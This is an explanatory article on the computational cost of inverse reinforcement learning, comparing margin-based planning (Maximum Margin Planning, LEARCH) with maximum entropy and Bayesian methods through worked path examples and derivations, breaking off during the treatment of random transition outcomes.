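# Planners and partition functions: the computational cost of learning rewards from demonstrations

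## What reward learning must compute at every step

Reward learning, which most of the literature calls inverse reinforcement learning, means inferring what an expert is trying to achieve from examples of their behaviour. The input is a set of recorded behaviours, such as the routes a driver took. The output is a reward function, a rule that scores situations and actions so that the recorded behaviour looks like a sensible choice. A machine can then use that rule to plan in places the expert never went.

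Much of the early work came out of robotics. A mobile robot's planner needs a number for how bad it is to cross each patch of ground, and engineers used to set these numbers by hand, watch the robot drive, and adjust them. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) proposed learning the numbers from example routes, because a designer usually knows quite well what the robot should do but finds it much harder to choose numbers that make the robot do it. The obvious alternative is to copy the expert's actions directly. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A robot that has learned to prefer fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through a junction the expert never reached, where a robot that copies turns would have no example to follow.

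### Paths, features and costs

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a planning problem defined by states, actions, the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward or a cost. A cost is a negative reward. Roboticists usually speak of costs because their planners minimise, and that convention is convenient here too. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. A path is the sequence of states and actions that results from following a policy. If every action always has its intended effect, the MDP is a map of places and connections, and a deterministic policy produces exactly one path from a given start.

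Features are the measurements that come with each state or move: slope, vegetation, the type of road. Adding them up along a path gives the path's feature counts, for instance so many metres of road and so many metres of grass. Most of the classic methods assume that cost is linear in the features, so that

cost of a path = w₁ × (count of feature 1) + w₂ × (count of feature 2) + …

The learner knows the map, the features and the expert's demonstrated paths, and must learn only the weights w. When actions have uncertain outcomes, a policy determines only the expected number of visits to each state, called its state visitation frequencies. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and summing over all states gives the expected feature counts.

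Because the cost is linear in the features, a learner whose behaviour has the same expected feature counts as the expert's also has the same expected cost, whatever the true weights are. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng built a learning method on this fact in 2004. The learner can do as well as the expert without finding the expert's weights, which the demonstrations do not determine. For example, if every weight is zero, every path has zero cost, so any demonstration is optimal, but the weights do not explain why the expert chose it. Each method therefore needs a further principle for choosing among the candidate weights, and that principle determines what the learner has to compute.

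### A loop around a planning problem

The learner starts with initial weights, works out what behaviour they imply, compares that behaviour with the demonstrations, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. It then repeats the process. The repeated adjustments form the outer loop. Working out what behaviour the current weights imply is the inner problem, which the learner must solve again after each adjustment because the new weights may assign a low reward to a path that had a high reward under the old ones.

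Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fit many of the field's methods to a template of this kind, and in their analysis, solving the inner problem takes most of the time in each pass. Solving an MDP takes time polynomial in its size, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. If each variable is divided into 100 steps, a position on a flat map has 10,000 possible values and the pose of a six-joint arm has a trillion.

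The meaning of "the behaviour that the weights imply" depends on the method. A margin method such as *Maximum Margin Planning* must find the lowest-cost path. This is argmax planning, since the lowest-cost plan is also the highest-reward plan, and robots already carry software for it. A maximum entropy method must compute how probability spreads over all the paths when a path's probability falls exponentially with its cost. A Bayesian method must determine which cost functions remain plausible given the demonstrations, which requires solving a planning problem for each candidate it evaluates.

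### Three paths and one step of learning

Suppose a robot has only three paths from a gate to a shed. Path A follows the road for 5 metres. Path B crosses 2 metres of grass, then follows the road for 2 metres. Path C crosses 3 metres of grass. The expert demonstrates path A. The learner starts with weights of (1, 1), so a metre of grass carries the same penalty as a metre of road.

| Path | Counts (grass, road) | Cost | exp(−cost) | Probability |
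|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (demonstrated) | (0, 5) | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.09 |
| B | (2, 2) | 4 | 0.0183 | 0.24 |
| C | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.0498 | 0.67 |

Margin learning uses only the cost column. The planner returns C, at a cost of 3, while the demonstration costs 5. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, take this gap of 2 as the measure of how suboptimal the demonstration looks, and their remedy is the natural one: make the features on the planned path more expensive and those on the demonstrated path cheaper. In numbers, the learner subtracts the counts of the best path from those of the demonstration:

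(0, 5) − (3, 0) = (−3, 5)

The gap widens fastest in this direction, so the learner moves the weights the opposite way. With a step size of 0.1, the weights go from (1, 1) to (1.3, 0.5). The path costs are now 2.5, 3.6 and 3.9, and A's is the lowest.

The maximum entropy method also uses the last two columns. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each path a probability of

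P(path) = exp(−cost of the path) / Z

where the partition function Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over all the paths. (They write the formula with rewards, so their exponent has no minus sign.) Here Z is about 0.0748, and dividing by it gives the probabilities in the table. The learner then averages the feature counts with these probabilities as weights. It expects 0.24 × 2 + 0.67 × 3, or about 2.49, metres of grass, and 0.09 × 5 + 0.24 × 2, or about 0.94, metres of road. The correction is again a subtraction:

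(0, 5) − (2.49, 0.94) = (−2.49, 4.06)

A step of 0.1 against the gradient gives weights of about (1.25, 0.59). The probability of A rises from 0.09 to about 0.51, with B at 0.25 and C at 0.24. A is now also the optimal path under these weights.

So the two updates differ only in what the learner compares the demonstration with, which is C alone in margin learning and a weighted average of A, B and C in maximum entropy learning. Their objectives are also nearly the same. Margin learning, in this bare form, reduces the demonstration's cost minus the lowest cost, 5 − 3 = 2. Maximum entropy learning reduces the negative logarithm of the demonstration's probability, which equals the demonstration's cost minus (−log Z), or 5 − 2.59 = 2.41. The quantity −log Z is a softened minimum, slightly below the lowest cost of 3 because A and B also contribute to Z. If both starting weights are multiplied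 by ten, C takes nearly all of the probability, so the softened minimum nearly equals the true minimum and the two corrections are almost identical.

The two methods differ on the second pass. The planner now returns A, so the difference between the demonstration and the best path is (0, 0), and margin learning in this basic form stops, although A may have won only narrowly. Loss augmentation is meant to prevent such narrow wins by lowering costs away from the demonstration before planning. The maximum entropy learner still computes a correction of about (−1.21, 1.93), because nearly half of the probability lies on paths that the expert did not take. With A as the only demonstration, it would never finish, because the probability of A approaches 1 only as the weights grow without limit. In practice, a penalty on large weights or early stopping ends the training. If the expert had taken each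 of the three paths at least once, some finite weights would reproduce the average counts exactly.

Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that an expert picks an action with a probability that rises exponentially with the value of acting optimally afterwards. If the robot in the same example makes its only choice at the gate, this gives the same path probabilities as the formula above, leaving aside discounting and with the paper's parameter for the expert's reliability set to 1. The two models give different probabilities once choices branch along the way. Suppose three candidate pairs of weights are equally likely beforehand. Under (1, 1), the demonstrated path, A, had a probability of 0.09. Under (2, 1), where grass is twice as bad as road, the paths cost 5, 6 and 6, and A has a probability of 0.58. Under (1, 2), the costs are 10, 6 and 3, and A's probability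 is below 0.001. Bayes' rule turns these into posterior probabilities of about 0.13, 0.86 and 0.001. The result is a posterior over rewards rather than an update of the weights, and computing each entry required solving the planning problem separately.

### Where the textbooks slip

Teachers still present margin and maximum entropy methods side by side. Gammelli and colleagues cover them in consecutive sections, and Oh's Seoul National University lecture *Robot Learning* puts them under a joint title. The pairing makes sense because their updates are similar, but some descriptions of the methods are wrong in a way that hides the inner problem.

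In Gammelli and colleagues' chapter, the equations for maximum entropy learning define a distribution over trajectories, or paths, although they write that the method "aims to find a distribution over reward functions". Arora and Doshi make the same mistake when they introduce this family of methods, but correct it a paragraph later. *Learning from Failures* (2025), a paper on the alignment of language models, makes a related mistake when it describes the maximum entropy principle as selecting, from all the reward functions that fit the demonstrations, the one with the fewest extra assumptions.

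Many distributions over paths have expected feature counts that match the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that favours no path more than the counts require. Their method produces a single vector of weights and does not measure how plausible other vectors are. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) correctly describes the choice as one "among all trajectory distributions", as does the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) in its own wording. The review adds that entropy over paths is adequate only when actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, it biases the model towards risk.

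The distinction matters because the two readings require different sums. Z sums over paths under one cost function, while the normalising constant of a Bayesian posterior sums over cost functions, with a planning problem inside every term. A reader who trusted the textbook sentence would wrongly expect maximum entropy learning to report how uncertain the costs are. Ramachandran and Amir's method does report this. It uses sampling, which needs only ratios of probabilities, so it avoids computing the normalising constant.

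The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues describes inverse reinforcement learning in general as alternating between updating the reward and updating the policy to maximise return under it. This fits margin learning, but the inner step of the exact maximum entropy method computes a sum instead of maximising return. The textbook's margin constraints also compare the expert only with the policies the learner has found so far, while those in *Maximum Margin Planning* cover every policy in the MDP.

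### When nobody can list the paths

With three paths, all of this is trivial to compute. Anyone who can fill in the cost column can fill in the others, so effort would be no reason to prefer one method over another.

A real road network has too many possible routes to list. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as an MDP with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, or about three ways onward from each segment. They discarded trips of fewer than 10 segments. With three options at each step, there are 59,049 possible sequences of 10 steps and around 7 × 10²³ of 50 steps. Margin learning has the same problem because it has one constraint for every alternative to the demonstration. Both methods therefore need algorithms that avoid listing every sequence, and these algorithms may differ in how much computation they require.

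When looking for the best path, a planner such as A* (a search algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance) can skip whole regions of the map once it is clear that the path does not run through them. No region can be skipped when computing Z exactly, because every path contributes a term, however small. Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected counts with a relative of the forward-backward algorithm from sequence modelling, which sweeps repeatedly over all the states and actions. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, but for Pittsburgh they still restricted the sum to a smaller class of reasonably good paths instead of including every path up to a fixed length. They did this partly to exclude routes that go in circles and partly because it was much faster. The posterior is harder still to compute, since a sampler has to move through many candidate cost functions and keep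 an optimal policy up to date for each. Ramachandran and Amir call the calculation for a single candidate "an expensive operation" and designed their sampler to reuse the previous solution.

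## Running the margin method with a planner in the loop

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff and colleagues avoid listing the alternatives to the demonstration by posing a single problem that an ordinary path planner can solve. That paper uses rewards, but the derivation below follows their version in *Learning to Search*, which uses costs.

### From one constraint per path to one plan

Every path receives a loss, a number that measures how far the path departs from the demonstration. The demonstration itself has a loss of zero. The simplest loss counts the steps that a path takes outside the demonstration. The learner then looks for weights such that, for every path,

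cost of the demonstration ≤ cost of the path − loss of the path

Each path's cost must exceed the demonstration's by a margin that grows with how much the path differs from the demonstration. This requires one inequality per path, or per policy if actions have random outcomes, so the number of inequalities grows exponentially with the size of the map.

However, if the inequality holds for the path with the smallest right-hand side, it holds for all the others as well. The whole set is therefore equivalent to

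cost of the demonstration ≤ minimum over all paths of (cost − loss)

Finding this minimum is called loss-augmented planning. The learner subtracts each step's loss from that step's cost, then runs the unmodified planner on the resulting cost map. The subtraction lowers the cost of every competing path relative to the demonstration.

In the three-path example, the bare version of the method stopped after one update, with weights of (1.3, 0.5). Now suppose paths A, B and C have losses of 0, 1 and 2.

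| Path | Cost | Loss | Augmented cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (demonstrated) | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| B | 3.6 | 1 | 2.6 |
| C | 3.9 | 2 | 1.9 |

B exceeds its required margin by 0.1. C costs 1.4 more than A but should cost at least 2 more, so it falls short of its margin by 0.6. The planner therefore returns C, and learning continues. The correction is again (−3, 5). With the step size halved to 0.05, the weights become (1.45, 0.25), and the augmented costs of A, B and C become 1.25, 2.4 and 2.35. A now costs less than both B and C by at least the required margins.

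### Slack and the hinge objective

The inequalities do not settle the size of the weights. Multiplying all the weights by ten turns A's lead of 1.1 over B into a lead of 11 without changing the robot's route, so a learner could meet any margin by inflating the weights. Ratliff and colleagues therefore look for the smallest weights that satisfy the inequalities. Real demonstrations also contradict each other, and often no weights satisfy everything. To allow for this, each demonstration gets a slack variable, the amount by which it may miss its margin, and the learner minimises

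average slack + (λ/2) × (squared length of the weight vector)

where λ sets the price of large weights relative to missed margins. At the optimum, each slack is exactly as large as the violation, because any excess would only add to the total. Substituting the violation for the slack removes the constraints altogether and leaves the objective

R(w) = average over demonstrations of [cost of the demonstration − min over paths of (cost − loss)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

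This is called the hinge form, after the hinge loss of the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that also maximises a margin. The bracketed term is never negative, because the demonstration is one of the paths and its loss is zero.

Nor can the bracket be smaller than the loss of the path that the robot would actually drive. That path is the cheapest on the unaltered map, so it costs no more than the demonstration, and

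loss of the driven path ≤ cost of the demonstration − cost of the driven path + loss of the driven path ≤ the bracket

Lowering R therefore lowers an upper bound on the robot's error. For example, with the original weights of (1, 1), the bracket is 5 − 1 = 4, and the driven path, C, has a loss of 2.

The loss also rules out the useless solution in which every weight is zero. With those weights, the augmented costs are 0, −1 and −2, so the bracket is 2 instead of 0.

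### A slope made of feature counts

For any fixed path, cost minus loss is a linear function of the weights, and its slope is the path's feature counts. The minimum over many such functions has a kink wherever the best path changes. R contains the negative of this minimum, so R is convex but has no gradient at the kinks.

A subgradient does the job instead. For a convex function, it is any vector g for which the plane with slope g through the current point never rises above the function. The slope of whichever path is currently best supplies one, which gives

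subgradient of R = average of [counts of the demonstration − counts of the loss-augmented best path] + λ × weights

This is the subtraction from the example plus a term that shrinks the weights. Ties need no special treatment. If A and C had equal augmented costs, the planner could return either, and the correction would be (0, 0) or (−3, 5), both of which are valid subgradients.

The full algorithm runs as follows.

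1. Choose starting weights. Ratliff and colleagues start from zero.
2. For each demonstration, compute the cost of every step on its map from the features and the current weights.
3. Subtract the loss of each step.
4. Run the planner from the demonstration's start to its goal on the altered map.
5. Subtract the feature counts of the returned path from those of the demonstration, average the differences over all the demonstrations, and add λ times the weights.
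6. Move the weights a small distance in the opposite direction.
7. If some costs are now too low for the planner, move the weights back towards the permitted range.
8. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of passes is complete.

Each pass calls the planner once per demonstration, and the remaining work is addition along two paths. When outcomes are random, an MDP solver replaces the path planner and expected visits replace the steps of a path. The rest of the procedure is the same.

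A step can increase R, which is why researchers avoid the name "subgradient descent". In *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich return the best weights found instead of the last ones. They also warn against line search, which adjusts each step until the objective falls, because it can get stuck away from the minimum on a function with kinks.

In the first experiments, Ratliff and colleagues ran A* on grids in which each cell connects to its eight neighbours. After training on a single example path along a road, the planner followed roads in a different part of a satellite image, but after training on a path through woodland, with the same image features, it kept to the trees.

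They also trained a classifier to predict the next cell directly, without a planner. It usually predicted between 70% and 85% of steps correctly, yet the resulting paths matched the examples poorly. This is not surprising, because if errors were independent, a classifier that is right 85% of the time would get 50 steps in a row right about once in 3,400 attempts. A planner at least always returns a connected path to the goal.

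### Why not a standard solver?

Linear programming can also eliminate the exponential list. Each state gets a variable for its value, the augmented cost of getting from there to the goal. This value must not exceed the augmented cost of any available action plus the expected value of the next state. The largest value these constraints allow at the start equals the minimum that the planner would have found. The learner can then require that the demonstration's cost be at most the value at the start plus the slack.

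The result is a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints and can be solved with off-the-shelf software. It has the same optimum as R, but instead of an exponential number of constraints, it has one per state-action pair, plus one for the demonstration.

A map of 1,000 by 1,000 cells with eight moves per cell still gives a million variables and eight million constraints for a single demonstration. Ten demonstrations on maps of that size give 80 million constraints, and the solver has to handle them together because they share the weights, whereas a planner needs only one map at a time. Solving the program is at least as hard as solving one MDP by linear programming, and specialised planners usually outperform linear programming at that task. Ratliff and colleagues write that a generic solver often could not represent path-planning problems that their method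 solved quickly.

The measurements behind this argument come from a labelling task, not from planning. Ratliff and colleagues used a problem that required labelling every laser point in a scan as building, tree, shrub or another class. Earlier researchers had posed it as a margin-based quadratic program and solved it with CPLEX, a commercial solver. CPLEX needed so much memory that they could train on only about 30,000 of the 20 million available points. On the same data, the subgradient method passed CPLEX's best objective value after 1,950 iterations, which took about 65 minutes, as long as CPLEX had reportedly taken. A variant that rescales its steps using past subgradients needed about 15 minutes. The plain method was therefore no faster than CPLEX at this size, but its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of training points, which would have allowed a far larger training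 set.

Cutting-plane training is a third kind of solver, intermediate between the other two. It keeps a short list of violated constraints, solves a small quadratic program over that list, and finds the next constraint to add through loss-augmented planning, the same inner problem the other two solvers depend on. In *Cutting-Plane Training of Structural SVMs*, Joachims, Finley and Yu (2009) report that their version is typically several orders of magnitude faster than older methods on large datasets.

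### What the theory guarantees

The guarantees for batch training depend on the term (λ/2)‖w‖², which makes R strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. Suppose the step size α is constant and no larger than 1/λ, and no subgradient near the minimum is longer than C. Ratliff and colleagues show that the part of the squared distance to the minimum that depends on the starting point then shrinks by a factor of (1 − αλ) on each pass, which is linear convergence. The weights converge only to a region around the minimum, with a radius of at most √(αC²/λ), because updates with a constant step size keep jumping back and forth across the kinks in R.

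In the three-path example, the correction (−3, 5) has a length of about 5.8, which approximates C if the small shrinkage term is ignored. With λ = 0.1 and a step of 0.1, the initial squared distance term halves every 69 passes, but the guaranteed radius is 5.8, several times the length of the weight vector. A step of 0.001 reduces the radius to 0.58 but raises the number of passes per halving to nearly 7,000. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how many planner calls a real problem will take.

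Steps that shrink as r/t on pass t, for some constant r, do reach the minimum, but at a slower, sublinear rate. The two steps in the example, 0.1 and then 0.05, follow this rule with r = 0.1. The sum of the steps must still grow without limit, because if the steps shrink too fast, the weights could stop short of the minimum.

A separate result covers learning on the job. In each round the robot receives a new map, plans a path with its current weights, and only then sees the correct path. Assume that the features in each state have a length of at most 1 and that some weight vector w* would, in hindsight, have met every margin. After n rounds, the total loss of the robot's chosen paths is at most

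‖w*‖ √(n(1 + ln n))

if the learner sets λ according to n and ‖w*‖, both of which it would have to know in advance. (Substituting that λ into the preceding line of the paper gives twice this amount, which does not affect the growth rate.) The total grows more slowly than n, so the average loss per round tends to zero. Between 100 and 10,000 rounds, the bound on the average falls by a factor of about seven.

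The bound does not depend on the size of the map because the margins scale with the loss. If the margin were the same for every wrong path, the bound would be much weaker and would grow with the map. In their follow-up, Ratliff and colleagues drop the assumption that w* is perfect and add its margin violations to the bound. The new bound limits regret, which is how much worse the learner does than the best fixed weights in hindsight. If no weights explain the expert well, a learner with low regret can still drive badly.

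### LEARCH: learning the logarithm of the cost

All of this assumes that cost is linear in the features, and good features are hard to find. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues gave the linear method a greyscale overhead image, five blurred copies of it and a constant as features. The best cost map it found had nearly the same high cost everywhere, so the planner took a straight line to the goal. They then let the learner build new features with small regression trees, and the first one mostly detected roads. However, to keep costs positive, this early version had to rerun the whole linear method in each round.

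*Learning to Search*, by Ratliff and colleagues, describes a simpler replacement called LEARCH, short for "learning to search". It uses functional gradient descent, which adjusts the cost function itself instead of a fixed list of weights. The functional gradient specifies only where along the two paths the cost should rise or fall, so a regression model extends these changes to the rest of the feature space.

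1. Set the log-cost to zero everywhere, so that every step costs 1.
2. For each demonstration, exponentiate the log-cost, subtract the loss and run the planner.
3. Label the feature vectors along the planned path +1 and those along the demonstrated path −1.
4. Fit a regression model or classifier that predicts the labels from the features.
5. Multiply its output by a small step size and add the result to the log-cost.
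6. Repeat from step 2, and at the end return the exponential of the log-cost.

The labels cancel where the two paths pass through the same terrain. In the three-path example, the planner first returns C, so grass receives +1 and road −1. If the fitted model reproduces these labels and the step size is 0.1, each round multiplies the cost of grass by 1.105 and the cost of road by 0.905. After six rounds, the cost per metre is 1.82 for grass and 0.55 for road, and A meets both margins. The road's cost can approach zero but never reach it. The additive method would reach zero with a second step of 0.1, since 0.5 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.

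Multiplication also spreads the costs out quickly. After 20 rounds of updates in the same direction, one terrain would cost 55 times as much as the other. Ratliff and colleagues consider this range natural for robots, because a boulder is much worse than a track.

If the regression model is linear, the sum of all the rounds is linear too, and the final cost is the exponential of a weighted sum of features. This log-linear version takes as little computation to evaluate as the original. When fitted by least squares, it also fixes a weakness of the linear method, in which a feature with a scale ten times wider than the others tends to dominate.

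In one test, log-linear LEARCH converged within 20 iterations, while linear Maximum Margin Planning still had a substantially worse objective value after 300. Every iteration requires a planner run for each demonstration, so LEARCH potentially reduces the most computationally demanding step fifteenfold. But the comparison favours LEARCH because the features, again blurred greyscale images, were deliberately weak to bring out the difference. The two methods also differed in their optimiser, not only in the form of the cost.

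A second, fairer comparison used stronger features, including colour classes and texture, and trained both the linear and log-linear cost functions by functional gradients, with the linear costs cut off at a minimum value. The log-linear version again did clearly better on validation paths. This supports the paper's explanation that the advantage comes from the wider range of costs.

In exchange, LEARCH has weaker guarantees. The objective is convex in the cost function but not in its logarithm, so the convergence theorem for the linear method does not apply. Ratliff and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small step along the exact functional gradient lowers the objective. In practice the learner follows the regression model's approximation to that gradient, and they leave the theory of that case to future work. Early stopping replaces the penalty on large weights. Despite the weaker guarantees,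 Silver, Bagnell and Stentz applied the approach to the off-road robot Crusher in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (2010).

### Choosing a loss, and the trouble with negative costs

The loss must be a sum over state-action pairs, because the planner works only from a map of step costs. The number of steps off the demonstrated path is such a sum. A loss of 1 for any path that differs from the demonstration can't be written this way, because the cost of a step would depend on whether the path had already left the demonstrated one.

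Plain counting penalizes a path one cell to the side of the demonstration as much as one on the far side of a hill. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results with a smoothed loss that rises gradually with distance from the demonstration, which also makes the learner less sensitive to small errors in the demonstration. An engineer can also add knowledge through the loss by marking certain places as especially bad, which forces a large margin against paths through them.

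Negative costs are a more awkward problem. A* and Dijkstra's algorithm cannot handle them, and if a loop has a negative total cost, no lowest-cost route exists, because every extra lap reduces the total. The margin objective does not prevent negative costs. In the three-path example, the smallest weights that meet both margins are about (0.18, −0.29), which give every metre of road a negative cost. Implementations therefore restrict the weights. If all features are non-negative, setting negative weights to zero prevents negative costs, though A* needs costs strictly above zero. The alternative is to require every cost on the training maps to exceed a small positive constant and, after each update, to correct the worst violation repeatedly until none remains. LEARCH avoids the problem by exponentiating, which keeps every cost positive.

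These measures keep costs from turning negative before the loss is subtracted, but a step's cost can still turn negative afterwards. Under the final weights of (1.45, 0.25), a metre of some other road with a loss of 0.5 would have an augmented cost of −0.25. The exponential in LEARCH does not prevent this, because the subtraction comes after it. Ratliff and colleagues describe no remedy in either paper.

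Several are available, each with a price:

- Keep every cost above the largest loss per step. The objective stays convex, but cheap terrain can no longer be very cheap.
- Scale the loss down, which weakens the margin.
- Cut augmented costs off at a small positive number. This is easy, but the planner then solves a slightly different problem and the correction is no longer an exact subgradient.
- Switch to a planner that accepts negative steps, such as the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which is slower and still fails if there are negative loops.

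Adding the same constant to every step is not a remedy because it penalises paths with many steps and so changes which path is best.

### When the planner is only approximate

The derivation also assumes that the planner finds the minimum, but planners for robots with many joints often return a good path instead of the best one. Suppose that in the three-path example, under weights of (1.3, 0.5), such a planner overlooks C and returns A. The correction is then zero, and learning stops with C's margin still violated. If the planner returns B instead, the mistake is detectable, because B's augmented cost of 2.6 exceeds the demonstration's 2.5 and the planner could have returned the demonstration. Comparing these two values takes almost no computation, but it does not catch the mistake when the planner returns A.

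Ratliff and colleagues tried to prove that small planning errors do little harm. They show that if each subgradient is wrong by at most a fraction γ of the objective, the long-run bound on the average loss rises only by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). They also show that an approximate planner yields an approximate subgradient, but concede that it is not the kind the first result needs. A planner's guarantee usually limits its error relative to the cost of the whole path, whereas the objective is a difference between two path costs. On a route that costs 100, a planner accurate to 10% can be off by 10 even when that difference is less than 1.

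Kulesza and Pereira show in *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference* that the worry is justified. They study labelling problems, in which the learner scores every joint assignment of labels to a set of connected nodes and must find the best one, which corresponds to the best path.

Kulesza and Pereira's first example has three nodes and three pairs of nodes. Each pair adds a score if its two nodes agree, but only one pair can agree at a time, so with scores of 4, 3 and 3 the best labelling scores 4. A common approximation, linear programming relaxation, allows fractional labels. It can assign each node half of each of its two labels, which adds half of every score, for a total of 5. Although the relaxed score never exceeds the true best by more than a factor of 3/2, Kulesza and Pereira prove that no weights make the relaxed method return the right labels for a training set made of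 the three arrangements of these scores, while equal weights do so with exact inference.

In the second example, suitable weights exist but the learner moves away from them. Inference is approximated with loopy belief propagation, in which neighbouring nodes exchange messages until the messages stop changing. This gives some nodes about 9% too much influence. The learner is a perceptron, which uses the same subtraction of feature counts but without a loss. The weights (1, −1) would label both training cases correctly under the approximation, but each pass through the data changes the weights by (−0.05, 0.05), which is the opposite direction. The updates lead towards (−1, 1), which would be correct if inference were exact.

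Kulesza and Pereira also show that the usual perceptron proof still holds under relaxation, because relaxation amounts to exact optimisation over a larger set of candidates. If some weights separate the data by a margin even against the fractional candidates, the perceptron makes a finite number of mistakes.

Finley and Joachims (2008), in *Training Structural SVMs when Exact Inference is Intractable*, generalize this into a distinction between undergenerating and overgenerating methods, and test it. An undergenerating method, such as greedy search or loopy belief propagation, considers only some of the valid candidates, so it can miss the worst violation and training may end with constraints unmet. An overgenerating method, such as relaxation, considers all the valid candidates and some invalid ones. The invalid ones add unnecessary constraints, which may make the weights worse than the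 optimum, but the weights still satisfy every real constraint to within the chosen tolerance.

They trained on six datasets in which each item can have several labels, and measured the percentage of wrong labels. On Reuters news articles, training with loopy belief propagation gave an error of 15.8%, no better than assigning every article the same labels. Exact training gave 5.6% and relaxation 6.4%. Exact training was significantly better than relaxation on two of the six datasets and significantly worse on two others. The failure that Kulesza and Pereira constructed did not occur, apparently because fractional answers always incur some loss in training, which leads to weights that avoid them.

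Finley and Joachims also deliberately degraded an exact method so that its answers reached only a set fraction of the best score. At 90%, test error on the four real datasets stayed within one percentage point of exact training, but on one synthetic dataset it nearly doubled, from 6.9% to 13.2%. At 70%, test error on a video dataset rose from 18.8% to 30.0%. A moderate loss in score is therefore often harmless, but its size alone does not predict how much test error will rise.

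Neither paper tests path planners, so applying the results to robots requires some extrapolation. A planner that runs out of time or samples a limited number of routes undergenerates, which is the less safe kind of approximation. A planner that ignores the vehicle's turning circle overgenerates, since it considers every drivable path and some undrivable ones. The experiments also give a reason to train with the planner that the robot will later use. On a dataset of yeast genes, a model trained with exact inference had 20.2% error when it also predicted with exact inference, and 45.9% when it predicted with the relaxation.

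## Running the maximum entropy method with soft value iteration

Maximum entropy learning needs expected feature counts, which an ordinary planner does not return. Ziebart and colleagues showed in 2008 how to compute them by dynamic programming, which breaks a problem into smaller ones and stores their answers for reuse.

### Why the gradient is a difference of feature counts

Averaged over several demonstrations, the negative log probability that the learner minimises is

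average cost of the demonstrations + log Z

The gradient of the first term is the average feature counts of the demonstrations. For the second, each path adds exp(−cost) to Z, and raising the weight of a feature changes that contribution at a rate of minus the path's count of the feature times exp(−cost). Summing these rates and dividing by Z gives minus the expected count. Together,

gradient = demonstrated counts − expected counts

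At the minimum, the model's expected feature counts equal those of the demonstrations, which is also the aim of Abbeel and Ng's method. On a deterministic map, the objective is convex, like the margin objective, but also smooth. Standard optimisers with a line search therefore work on it, although Ziebart and colleagues used exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding to it.

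Computing the expected counts is the hard part. With three options at each of 50 steps, a computer that added up a billion sequences per second would take more than 22 million years to compute one gradient.

### Two passes instead of a list

Paths that meet at a junction have the same options from there on, and the exponential of a sum is a product. The learner can therefore add up the continuations once and multiply the result by the weight of each way of arriving. On a deterministic map, let Z(s) be the sum of exp(−cost) over all paths from state s to the goal. Then

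Z(s) = sum over actions of exp(−cost of the action) × Z(next state)

with Z = 1 at the goal.

In the three-path example, suppose B and C share their first 2 metres of grass. At the junction where they split, B turns onto the road for 2 metres and C crosses 1 more metre of grass. Under weights of (1, 1), Z at the junction is exp(−2) + exp(−1), or 0.503. At the gate it is exp(−5) + exp(−2) × 0.503, or 0.0748, the same value that listing the three paths gave.

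| Move | exp(−cost) × Z at its end | Probability at that point | Expected uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate to shed by road | 0.0067 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Gate to junction over grass | 0.0681 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| Junction to shed by road | 0.1353 | 0.269 | 0.245 |
| Junction to shed over grass | 0.3679 | 0.731 | 0.665 |

The probability of each move is its entry in the second column divided by Z at the place where the move starts. The last column comes from a pass in the other direction. The robot starts at the gate once and reaches the junction 0.910 times on average, where it takes one move with probability 0.269 and the other with probability 0.731. On average, it crosses 2 × 0.910 + 0.665, or 2.49, metres of grass and 5 × 0.090 + 2 × 0.245, or 0.94, metres of road, as before.

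For a deterministic map with one goal and paths of at most N moves, the whole procedure is:

1. Compute the cost of every action from its features and the current weights.
2. Set Z to 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else.
3. Sweep N times over all the other states, each time recomputing Z(s) from the previous sweep's values. This is the backward pass.
4. In each state, divide each action's term by Z(s) to get the action's probability.
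5. Place one expected visit at the start and spread it along the actions according to these probabilities, N times over. This is the forward pass.
6. Add up the visits over all the steps to get the state visitation frequencies, and multiply them by the features.
7. Subtract these expected counts from the demonstrated ones, take a gradient step, and return to step 1.

On a map with loops, an action's probability depends on how many moves remain, so an exact forward pass requires the stored values from every sweep. Ziebart and colleagues keep only the last set of probabilities and use it at every step to approximate an unlimited horizon. This approximation is accurate if N is large enough for the probabilities to have settled.

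Each pass handles every state-action pair once per step, so one iteration takes about 2 × N × (number of pairs) multiplications and additions. For the Pittsburgh network, with 900,000 actions and a horizon of N = 100 moves, that is 180 million operations. A new destination changes where the backward pass starts, so the learner must repeat the work for each destination in the training set.

### Random outcomes and the problem of luck

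When an action can lead to several states, the agent controls only part of the path. Ziebart and colleagues handle this in the 2008 paper by imagining that nature fixes the result of every action in advance. Given one such set of results, the MDP is deterministic and the original formula applies. The exact distribution averages over all possible sets, which is generally intractable, so they assume that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every set. This leaves

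P(path) ≈ exp(−cost) / Z × (product of the transition probabilities along the path)

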